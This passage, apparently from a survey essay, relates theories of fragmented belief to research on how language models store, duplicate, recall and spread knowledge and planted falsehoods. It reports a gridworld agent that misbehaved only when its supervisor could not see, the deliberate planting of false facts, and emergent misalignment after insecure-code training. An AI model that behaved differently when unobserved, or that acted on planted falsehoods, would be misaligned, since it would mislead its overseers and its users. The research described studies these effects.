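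Even models that already have experts need this kind of intervention. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for moving dangerous knowledge into a few removable experts. Only those experts are trained on dangerous texts, and the router cannot send other texts to them. The original experts gradually lose the dangerous knowledge they learned in ordinary training.

### What the need for force shows

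Ordinary training may still separate a network's knowledge into parts. These researchers wanted to remove a subject completely and to know in advance where it would be. A network that divided its knowledge sharply by task, such as closing brackets, instead of by subject, such as virology, would not have helped them.

The results do show that a network rarely divides along a particular line just because people would find that useful, and that division need not reduce performance much if the parts share a core. Trained networks resemble the artificial-retina networks in that many arrangements perform about equally well, so requiring good performance does not select for the divided ones.

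But once a division has started, training may maintain it. Cloud and colleagues confined learning about the token "California" to a single number in a model's internal state, and found that this number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this absorption. They think it happens because a part that already helps with a subject reduces the error on related examples, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

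Roland and colleagues found a similar effect when they labelled only half of their training texts by subject. With a module switched off, the model kept 60 per cent of ordinary performance on the removed subject, by their measure of training. When only the labelled texts were left out, it reached 85 per cent, because it learned the subject from the unlabelled ones. They aren't sure that absorption is the right explanation. If it is, ordinary training might mainly lack something to start a division, and a small accident early in training could sometimes start one.

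### What the two arguments predict for training

None of these experiments tested Egan's or Cherniak's argument. The predictions that follow are inferences from how training works, and they apply to ordinary training, without any of the methods for forcing information into separate parts.

**Error containment.** Training on text resembles Spinoza's library in that it adjusts the weights towards whatever a text contains, without first checking whether it is true. A network trained on unreliable texts might therefore benefit from a quarantine that keeps false information from spreading, but training will create one only if that spread increases the error on the training examples.

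Suppose that 100 training passages contain the same false claim, and that 50 others are easier to predict using the truth. A network that used the false claim everywhere would do badly on the 50, so training would favour one that used it only in passages like the 100 and did well on all 150. Without the 50 passages, the two networks would do equally well and training would favour neither, even if using the false claim everywhere later caused a thousand mistakes once people started using the network.

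**Computation for updating.** A dense network (one without experts) uses all its weights on every token, so it has no search to shorten. Dividing its knowledge into separate parts would not reduce the computation in each training step either, because that depends on the size of the network and the length of the text, not on how the network has organised its knowledge.

A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by using only some of its weights for each token. But its engineers fix the number of experts that each token uses, so the model saves the same amount however it divides subjects among the experts. Cherniak's argument may explain why people build such models, but it does not predict what each expert will learn.

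Interference between old and new knowledge is a different kind of problem, and it could favour separation. When training mixes all subjects, any damage to the network's knowledge of one subject increases the error the next time that subject comes up, and training repairs the damage. During fine-tuning on a single subject, the older subjects may never come up, so nothing penalises the network for forgetting them. The simulated animals had an advantage here because evolution selected them for their performance over their whole lives, including what they remembered when summer came back.

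A network that is short of capacity should share information between contexts where it can, because storing the same information twice uses more of its weights than storing it once. This pressure to share weakens as a network grows, unless the amount it has to learn grows as fast.

The skull example shows that training does not always find the arrangement that shares the most structure. Gradient descent could reproduce the picture only after the experimenters converted the evolved network's compact wiring into a larger set of layers, and the trained network used far more distinct patterns than the original. The extra space seems to have been necessary for training, and it seems to have been filled with duplicates.

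**Context.** Training does favour different answers in different contexts if some cue predicts which answer the examples will reward. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each correct in half of the training examples. A network that ignores the context can do no better than give each a probability of one half, which leaves it with one bit of uncertainty, as much as in the toss of a fair coin. If a cue predicts the right answer with probability *q*, a network that uses it can reduce this uncertainty by

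1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*).

| How often the cue predicts the answer | Uncertainty the cue removes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

Standard training of language models directly penalises this kind of uncertainty, so a reliable cue creates pressure to form separate parts, whether or not the answers are true. If astrology columns and astronomy textbooks disagree about the influence of Mars, a network will predict both better by keeping track of which one it is processing.

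An experiment by Cloud and colleagues shows the same thing in a network that learns from rewards. A simulated agent moved around a small grid with a diamond on one square and a ghost on another. It lost a point for reaching the ghost if its supervisor could see what was on that square, and gained a point if the supervisor could not. The agent could tell which squares' contents the supervisor could see. Under ordinary training, it learned to avoid the ghost when the supervisor could see it and to go to a nearby ghost otherwise.

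*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules evolve when the same genes have to produce different patterns of activity in different conditions, such as in different parts of a body. Separate modules then allow a new pattern to evolve without disrupting an old one.

If this is right, the fragments that training produces will usually follow differences in language, style or source. They would resemble the stores Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe, which depend on where a person learned something, more than Egan's quarantine. They would match the quarantine only when unreliable texts have a recognisable style. More capacity would not remove the pressure to fragment, since a larger network can usually detect subtler cues.

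### Modular wiring and fragmented belief

A network can be modular without being fragmented. The networks that processed input from the artificial retina often had separate parts for the left and right sides, but they combined the results of both in every answer. Similarly, Roland and colleagues could switch on all of their model's modules at once, making all its knowledge available together, without making it worse at any of the subjects.

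The same model would behave like a fragmented believer if its developer switched the virology module on for approved laboratories and off for everyone else. Its access table would have a row for each kind of customer, with different information in each row. The two cases would have the same wiring and differ only in when each part was active.

A network can also be fragmented without being modular. Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. When they asked it to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. GPT-3 has no separate experts, yet it did not apply the ability it used for stationery to the question about birds. Six trials with an old model are only an illustration, and newer models are much less likely to make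 this mistake.

The duplicate mechanisms in the network that draws the skull match perfectly in the finished picture, so the network's behaviour doesn't reveal the duplication. The duplication could still matter if the network had to learn something new. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network with separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics could learn a better method for calculus and keep using the old one for physics. Two mechanisms that gave the same answers at the end of training would then start to give different ones.

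Researchers therefore cannot tell from a map of a network's connections whether the network is fragmented. They have to test whether it uses the same information in different circumstances, and test it again after further training has changed some of the information it has stored.

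## Language models that learn the same fact more than once

The network that drew a skull with separate mechanisms for its two sides had learned one thing twice. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, looked for the same duplication in language models. Training texts contain the same facts in English and Swahili, the same procedures in the programming languages Python and Haskell, and the same claims in formal notation and ordinary prose. A model could learn the shared content once and use it for every form, or it could learn it separately for each form, which Howe and Wingate call compartmentalization.

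A model that learns a fact twice is not necessarily fragmented, because the two copies may give the same answer to every question. But if the training texts contain a fact in only one form, a model that stores what it learns from each form separately will lack that fact when a question uses the other form.

### One text in several vocabularies

Real languages share names, numerals and borrowed words, which might help a model connect them. Howe and Wingate removed these clues by making artificial languages. Their models read text as numbered tokens from a list of 16,384. To write a text in a second form, they added 16,384 to every number, so "apple" had two numbers and the model was never told that they meant the same thing. Grammar and subject matter were the same in both forms, so a model could in principle reuse in one form everything it learned in the other.

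They trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to nearly a billion weights, on about 131 billion tokens divided equally among up to eight forms. They compared each model with one of the same basic design trained on only one form. With eight forms, a model with 41.9 million weights needed 5 times as many training steps to reach a given accuracy. Each form received an eighth of the text, so a model that shared nothing between forms might have needed 8 times as many steps, and the fivefold figure alone does not rule out some sharing.

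The stronger evidence is that further training did not close the gap. After a million steps the models had stopped improving, and those with more forms still had higher error. Howe and Wingate measure error in nats, a unit based on the probability a model gives the correct next token. In a model with 14.7 million weights, using two forms instead of one added 0.15 nats, which means the correct token got on average about 14 per cent less probability. Four forms added 0.31 nats, or about 27 per cent less probability. Using two forms still added about 0.15 nats in the largest model, which was 67 times as large.

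The smaller amount of text the models had seen in each form does not explain the result. When Howe and Wingate filled the second form with random tokens, the model learned English as efficiently as one trained only on English, even though half of its training text was useless. It learned less efficiently when they filled the second form with Russian or more English, because learning that text used capacity the model needed for the first form.

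### A shared solution that training does not find

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which normally starts out random. When Howe and Wingate gave all the copies of a token the same starting list, a model trained on several forms did as well as one trained on a single form. They also took a finished single-form model, copied its vocabulary, and continued training it on several forms. It recovered its old accuracy within 2 per cent of the original number of steps. So training can keep a shared arrangement, but it does not find one from an ordinary random start.

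In most conditions, the models went on learning the forms separately even after Howe and Wingate added translations, passages in which the same text appeared twice in two different forms. The models soon predicted the second version almost perfectly from the first. In the largest model with eight forms, the extra error stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 nats when translations made up no more than a quarter of the training text, and dropped to about 0.2 when they made up half. With two forms, adding translations raised the extra error from 0.15 to 0.24.

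Another remedy was a second training goal that rewarded the 14.7-million-weight model for having similar internal activity when given the same passage in two forms.

| Number of forms | Extra error, ordinary training | Extra error, with the added goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 6 | about 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 8 | about 0.42 | 0.07 |

The remedy had no effect with two forms but removed more than four fifths of the harm from duplication with six or eight. A penalty on large weights also had an abrupt effect. When translations made up three quarters of the text, a strong enough penalty let a model with six forms benefit from them, but no penalty that Howe and Wingate tried helped a model with five. They do not know why. Perhaps training strongly favors merging the forms only when there are so many that duplication wastes a lot of capacity. They ran most conditions only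 once, so the exact thresholds are uncertain, but the same pattern appeared with different remedies and in models of very different sizes.

### Real languages and real formats

Howe and Wingate trained models with 87 to 620 million weights on English and Chinese Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained other models on the same text with a separate vocabulary for each language, so that the languages had no tokens in common. The ordinary bilingual models predicted English only slightly better than these and clearly worse than models trained on English alone, so they had shared little between the languages. The training was short, and Howe and Wingate make no claim about larger models. They also did not test programming languages or formal notation.

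In another test, a model with 35 million weights learned facts about 15,000 invented people. The facts appeared as biographies, as questions with answers, or as both.

| Training text | Accuracy at completing biographies |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, with separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
| Both formats, with one vocabulary | 18.8% |

Whenever the training text included questions, the model learned to answer nearly all of them but did worse on the biographies. Keeping the two formats separate reduced this loss. This is some evidence that division can be useful, though the benefit was less competition for the model's capacity. However, when the formats had separate vocabularies, the model could use almost nothing it had learned in one format when tested in the other.

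Larger models also fail to carry some facts from one language to another. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) asked models about facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia. Howe and Wingate report that leading models consistently failed to recall such facts in other languages when they answered without reasoning first. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a stricter test. The experimenters trained an English model further on Persian text from which they had removed every mention of the people and things they planned to ask about, so the model could have learned the facts only in English. They found very little transfer. Persian is a hard case, because it uses a different script from English and shares almost no vocabulary with it.

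### A division with no error to contain

These results are a reason not to assume that a division exists because it is useful. In the artificial languages, every form contained the same kind of text and was equally reliable, so there were no errors to quarantine, which is the benefit Egan describes. The division also didn't reduce searching, the benefit Cherniak describes, because these models use all their weights on every token.

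The division made the models worse at the task they were being trained on, and a better arrangement was possible. The models did not share what they could even though they were short of capacity, which might be expected to encourage sharing. The usefulness of an arrangement is therefore a poor guide to whether training will produce it, and finding two separate bodies of information in a model is not enough to show that the separation helps the model.

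### Facts that answer one question and not another

A model may also have a fact but be able to use it to answer only some questions. The best-known example is the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 different wordings. When asked who composed it, the model gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time. If the training sentences had put the name before the description, the model almost never produced the name when given the description, and gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

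They found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given those parents' names, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, largely overcame the problem by also training models on text with the word order reversed and names left intact.

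By 2026, leading models had mostly closed the gap for well-documented facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts GPT-5 had stored, it recalled 82.9 per cent when the question followed the article's order and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. When it could reason before answering, the difference shrank to 2 percentage points.

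Texts often state real facts in both orders, so this does not show that training on one order now teaches the other. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) repeated the controlled test with a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights. After ordinary training, it still scored close to zero on reversed questions, even though it had seen many other facts in both orders. The reversal curse still describes what a model of that size learns from a fact seen in one order, but not what a leading model can answer about the world.

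Reversal is only part of a wider problem. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent. The recall test was demanding, since a model had to answer four differently worded questions about a fact, two of them reversed, and get each right more than half the time. Rewording a question made no significant difference, but the rarity of the fact did. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of facts from the least-read articles and 99.5 per cent from the most-read. It recalled 63.3 per cent of the stored facts from the least-read articles and 84.6 per cent of those from the most-read.

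### Putting two facts together

Early models also had trouble combining facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could recall each fact, but they did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born.

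The same models could usually combine the facts if they were allowed to write out the steps. They could also answer immediately if both facts had appeared in one training document, or if one of the facts came from their original training. Success with real facts varied widely. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* reports that the best models combined facts 80 per cent of the time when the link between them was a country, but only 5 per cent when it was a year.

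Later models do much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, without allowing written reasoning.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with a count from 1 to 300. The count contained no useful information, but it gave the models more tokens to process before they answered and raised Gemini's score on two-step questions from 46 to 60 per cent.

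GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, is better than earlier models at answering multi-step questions without written reasoning. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, asked it to take the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in 30 per cent. When the question described Belgrade only as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra still succeeded 70 per cent of the time and Sol never did. When Astra also had to identify the river from Einstein's birthplace, its score fell to 20 per cent. This was an informal study of 24 questions, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) also found an improvement on a larger set of tests. Astra scored 89 per cent on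 graduate-level science questions without written reasoning, compared with 64 per cent for GPT-5.5, and 77 per cent on competition mathematics, compared with 39.

So the failures of 2023 and 2024 do not mark a limit on what language models can do without writing out their reasoning. Models with downloadable weights are further behind. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested such models with reasoning switched off, using only facts that each model could recall. Three leading models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, combined two facts from memory 37 to 64 per cent of the time, and four or more facts at most 12 per cent of the time.

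One possible obstacle is the order in which a model uses its layers. To answer the question about Russ, it has to find Hay and then her birthplace. If the layers that hold the birthplace come before those that hold the marriage, the model has already passed the birthplace by the time it finds Hay. Balesni and colleagues tried to remove this obstacle by training the first fact into early layers and the second into later ones, but the models still failed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models found the linking item, such as Hay, but their later layers often did not use it. Subramani conjectures that one model, Astra, benefits from running the same layers more than once, which would give it several chances to retrieve a fact.

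### Does writing work like recall?

In the account of human memory that Cherniak uses, a belief can serve as a premise only while it is in short-term memory. A model's prompt and what it has written so far play a similar part. In the tests by Detkov and colleagues, the three models that often failed to combine two facts from memory succeeded every time when the prompt stated both. If a model first writes that Russ is married to Hay, it no longer has to find Hay and her birthplace in a single pass.

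Written reasoning also helps with questions that need only one fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared models with reasoning switched on and off and found that reasoning brought out correct answers that the models otherwise hardly ever gave, even in 100 attempts. To find out why, they changed what Gemini 2.5 Flash had written before it answered.

Some of the benefit came from extra computation. With the reasoning replaced by "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. This part of the effect is unlike recall, because the repeated text supplied no relevant information. On one set of questions, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse.

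The rest depended on the content of the reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts the model had mentioned, removed any that revealed the answer, and put the others in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This restored most of the benefit. They compare it to how thinking of one idea helps a person remember related ones. For example, someone trying to recall an actor's name may start by listing her films.

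The comparison with human recall therefore partly holds. Writing can help a model combine separately stored facts, and one fact can help it find another. But Astra's results show that a model can sometimes combine facts without writing. Written reasoning can also introduce mistakes. Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model invented a fact in its reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

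Models can also learn to recall stored facts better. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, reasoning models do not reason as well as they can about remembered facts. Telling them to think step by step could help, as could further training that rewarded correct answers.

### Separate stores or a poor route?

When a model gives a fact in answer to one question but not another, it may have stored the information for each question separately, or it may have a single record that it retrieves only for the first question. Bendaña and Mandelbaum saw no important difference between these possibilities in people. But in a model, separate records use more capacity, and someone correcting the model may have to change each of them. With a single record, a better prompt or more time to reason is enough for the model to retrieve the fact.

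If a model stores the fact separately for each form, learning it in one form should do little to speed up learning it in the other, and both copies should take up capacity. If the model stores the fact once but retrieves it poorly from some cues, a better cue should produce the missing answer without further training.

By these standards, Howe and Wingate have the best evidence for separate stores. They measured both learning speed and capacity, and compared their models with others that did share knowledge between the forms. Their models learned each form separately even though they could translate between the forms almost perfectly.

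A poor route to a stored fact better explains the results of Calderon and colleagues. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models built for reasoning had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5 to 20 per cent of those they had not stored. Reversed questions were also no harder than others when the models could choose from a list of answers. In this the models resembled Lucille, who recognised the name Gretl but could not produce it. A model could choose correctly using a single record that it can reach from only one end, so the result does not show that the models had stored the facts in both directions. If a model is asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and sees Oasis on the list, it can start from Oasis and recall where the band first played, which is the order in which it learned the fact.

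Some failures to share facts between languages also look like failures to retrieve a fact the model has stored. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that leading a model through other languages before it answered helped it recall facts that it had not recalled when asked directly. This worked even for facts that Wikipedia contains in the language of the question, so those failures were not simply due to the fact being missing from texts in that language.

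Remedies for the reversal curse, however, may work by creating a second record. Coda-Forno and colleagues studied training methods that hide words in a sentence and make the model fill them in. These methods raised accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities from almost nothing to between 45 and 86 per cent, but accuracy fell to zero if the model never had to fill in the item that the original sentence named first. They also compared the model's internal activity when it recalled a fact in each direction. The two patterns were far apart, and a simple statistical test could not reliably tell a fact and its reverse from certain other pairs of facts. This suggests two records, although the test could have missed a more complicated connection between them.

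Failing to combine two facts is weaker evidence of either kind. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) gave models a few short sentences stating when three people were born and who shared a birth year with whom, then asked for one of the years. Models with 8 billion weights answered correctly at most about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Separate storage cannot explain the failure, because every fact they needed was in the prompt. These models had not yet learned to combine facts at all without writing out the steps.

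None of these experiments changed a fact in one form to see whether the model's answers changed in the other, which would be a more direct test.

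## False facts planted in language models: how far does an error spread?

The most direct way to test whether a trained network keeps an error from spreading is to plant one and see where it turns up. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 short documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, set in a world where the claim was true. In one such world, bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on the documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

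If the error did not spread, the model would give the wrong temperature when asked about cakes and otherwise behave as before. Slocum and colleagues looked for wider effects by asking the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they get. A second model judged whether each answer was more consistent with the false claim or the truth.

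The errors spread. Unless the claim was absurd, the fine-tuned models usually acted on it in practical tasks, and they also used it when reasoning about matters several steps away. The false belief led to further false conclusions and guided many kinds of behaviour, so the models had neither of the protections Egan describes.

The models also gave the false answer just as often when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although all the training documents were in English. Other models had failed to carry facts from English to Persian. The variety of the training documents may explain the difference. When Slocum and colleagues replaced varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the model stated the claim about as readily, but was much less likely to use it in related reasoning.

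### Does the model hold on to the claim?

A model might repeat a planted claim but drop it when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. This reduced belief in the claims only slightly. The models also kept most of the claims through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.

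More reasoning did not help either. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most a tenth of cases. In one case, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on the planted 450°F.

This fits Egan's view that extra processing does not remove the need for containment, but the result may depend on how developers train these models. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives a model little reason to question what it firmly believes. A model trained to question its firm beliefs might find the mistake with the same amount of reasoning.

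Two other ways of planting a claim gave shallower results. When given a persuasive prompt that the claim was true, the model used it in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. This is more like going along with a claim than believing it. The other method, AlphaEdit, directly changes the weights that link a subject to a particular fact. It often planted one aspect of a claim but left the model's related reasoning unchanged. So an error can stay local simply because the method that introduced it was narrow.

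Slocum and colleagues examined the models' internal activity using probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, trained on ordinary true and false statements. For all but the most absurd claims, the probes usually classified the planted claim as true and the fact it had replaced as false.

A stricter test used a smaller Llama model with 20 false claims and 20 true ones planted in it. This time the probes were also trained on planted claims, and had to classify claims on a subject they had not seen. They identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before. Even the correct classifications may not show that the model represented the claims as false. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have detected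 that difference instead.

### Claims that conflict with what a model knows

The absurd claims produced something closer to fragmentation. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law. In the terms of Elga and Rayo's access table, the model had different information available for the two tasks.

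The model had learned the correct law from a vast amount of earlier text, and fine-tuning had only partly overridden it. That is enough to explain why the model separated the two, without supposing that it did so to limit the damage. On most of the tests, the probability that a model gave to the false answer before fine-tuning accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a study posted on an online forum, measured how planting false claims affected related beliefs in two smaller Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. It planted three of the absurd claims and used a probe to estimate how likely each model considered each claim and 20 statements that the claim would make more likely. The table gives the changes in these probabilities.

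| Planted claim | 3B: the claim | 3B: related statements | 8B: the claim | 8B: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Arithmetic depends on where you are | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The smaller model changed its responses to related statements in the expected direction, but it also changed its responses to unrelated ones, such as one about whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. The larger model's responses to unrelated statements mostly stayed the same, but in two of the three cases it failed to adjust its responses to the related ones.

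This result may not conflict with the wide spread that Slocum and colleagues found, because the tests were quite different. Some of the related statements were only loosely connected to the claim. For example, the discovery of a dwarf planet was supposed to make it more likely that schools had updated their science curricula. A model could reasonably accept the discovery and doubt the curriculum change.

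The same study found that training on false claims made true and false statements in general harder to tell apart. In the 8B model, the average gap between the probabilities of obvious truths and obvious falsehoods fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. However, training on correct mathematics problems also narrowed the gap, to 0.75, so training on an unusual kind of text may cause much of the damage, whether or not the text is false.

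### A colour that leaks

A false claim can spread because a model draws conclusions from it, but new information can also spread to logically unrelated topics. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on a text about hurricanes that ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards a model was more likely to describe sand, human skin and polluted water as vermilion.

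They repeated this with 1,320 texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. The texts ranged from plain facts to random words. In each experiment, one text replaced one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive training steps, while the model continued its ordinary training. The models came from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families.

To measure the spread, Sun and colleagues used prompts on the same theme that had nothing to do with the text, such as "The color of the sand typically is". Their score is the average, over these prompts, of

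probability of the keyword after training ÷ probability of the keyword before training.

A score of 1 means no spread. The spread was much weaker when the prompts had a different theme from the text, so a text about a colour had little effect on answers about countries or jobs.

The best predictor of this spread was how surprising the keyword was in its text before training. Keywords that the model gave a probability below about 1 in 1,000 usually leaked, while more predictable ones leaked very little. The pattern also appeared among the 110 texts that shared a keyword, so word rarity alone does not explain it. Three exposures to a text, 20 training steps apart, were enough to produce the pattern.

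The extra learning that a surprising word requires only partly explains the leak. In standard training, each step pushes up the score of the correct word in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the word's current probability. The first push is therefore almost the same for a word with a probability of 1 in 10 (0.9) as for one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 (0.999), but the less probable word needs more pushes to become likely. If these extra pushes caused the leak, the keyword should leak more the more a model memorised the text. Sun and colleagues found that relationship in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and they say they still do not understand the mechanism.

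They found two ways to reduce the leak. One was to rewrite the text with intermediate ideas that made the surprising word more predictable. On the 48 texts that had leaked most, this cut the score by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama. The other was to discard the largest 8 per cent of the changes to the weights. This cut the score by a median of 96 per cent in PaLM 2, with similar results in the other models, and the models still remembered the text.

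The second remedy shows that a network can learn a text without most of the unwanted spread, and without new parts or extra capacity. Ordinary training did not produce this result, presumably because nothing in the training examples penalised the spread.

Surprising words spread more in these experiments, while absurd claims took hold less firmly in those of Slocum and colleagues. These results are compatible because a model can become more likely to mention vermilion without accepting any claim about it. Slocum and colleagues also found this kind of leak when a model that had learned false claims about a drug for the disease ALS brought up the drug after being asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson.

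### Texts marked as false

Slocum and colleagues began every false document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. These warnings weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones, even though the model, when asked directly, easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy.

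Mayne and colleagues studied this effect in 2026 and named it negation neglect. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) uses some of their material to test a remedy. One set of about 10,000 documents describes the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In the marked version, a passage before and after each document says that none of it happened. Penman fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on plain and marked documents about this and other invented claims, and counted the answers that treated the claims as false.

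| Claims | Plain documents | Documents marked false | Plain documents with Penman's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran's Olympic victory | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| An invented dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other invented people and things | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The remedy is a set of small networks that alter the changes training makes to the model's weights. Penman had previously trained these networks to make a model treat its training documents as fiction when it answers. With them, the model learned both the content of the documents and that it was untrue. Penman tested this on only one fairly small model, and it stopped working when training changed the weights more slowly. But it shows that a network can store a claim together with a label marking it as false.

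According to Penman, Mayne and colleagues found that fine-tuning eventually moves a model away from a solution of this kind, even after the model has reached it. In Howe and Wingate's artificial languages, by contrast, training could preserve a shared arrangement but could not produce one.

These results only partly resemble automatic acceptance in people. Gilbert's participants made mistakes mostly when they were interrupted, whereas nothing interrupts a model in training, and every document includes the warning. A model also handles the warning correctly when the document is in its prompt, so it understands the text without accepting it, which Spinoza thought impossible. The failure lies in what training stores. That fits better with the rival explanation of Gilbert's results, in which people remember a statement but forget its label.

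Prior knowledge helps models as it helps people, since warnings worked best on the claims that the model had most reason to doubt.

The form of the training examples matters a great deal. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small models on 1,611 false claims, each with a correction the model had to give in reply, along with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers. The models' average rejection rate on 200 unseen false claims rose from 46 to 76 per cent. This training rewarded the models for rejecting the claim, whereas training on Penman's marked documents rewarded the model for predicting the false story.

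The test claims were new, so the models had learned a general habit, but it only partly carried over to other subjects. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84 per cent of new health claims and 62 per cent of political ones. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that too much of this training could make a model reject legitimate questions that sound like misinformation.

A model can also learn which sources to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), one random string of characters marked statements from a reliable source, and another marked statements from an unreliable one. After training had shown the model which string marked the reliable source, it was more likely to treat new statements with that string as true. Slocum and colleagues found no such effect when they attributed their false documents to well-known institutions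 instead of invented ones. Perhaps the model needs training examples in which trusting a source leads to better predictions, rather than just a famous name.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Bad behaviour can spread, just as false information can. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then produced praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice and lies about facts in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, fell to 47.4 per cent. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers want.

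A habit of writing bad code is not obviously a belief, but Egan's reason for containment still applies, because the training affected far more of the models' behaviour than its examples covered.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code in conversations where the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Those models seemed to behave normally elsewhere. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request gave an innocent explanation for the insecure code, so the model could learn to predict it without becoming malicious in general.

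The spread is uneven, but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that it is partly predictable. The model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted this activity in similar ways on training and test questions. As with the leaking colours, the spread depended on how the model was organised before fine-tuning.

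Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. Such a model may still exist, but training does not seem to reach one easily.

### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

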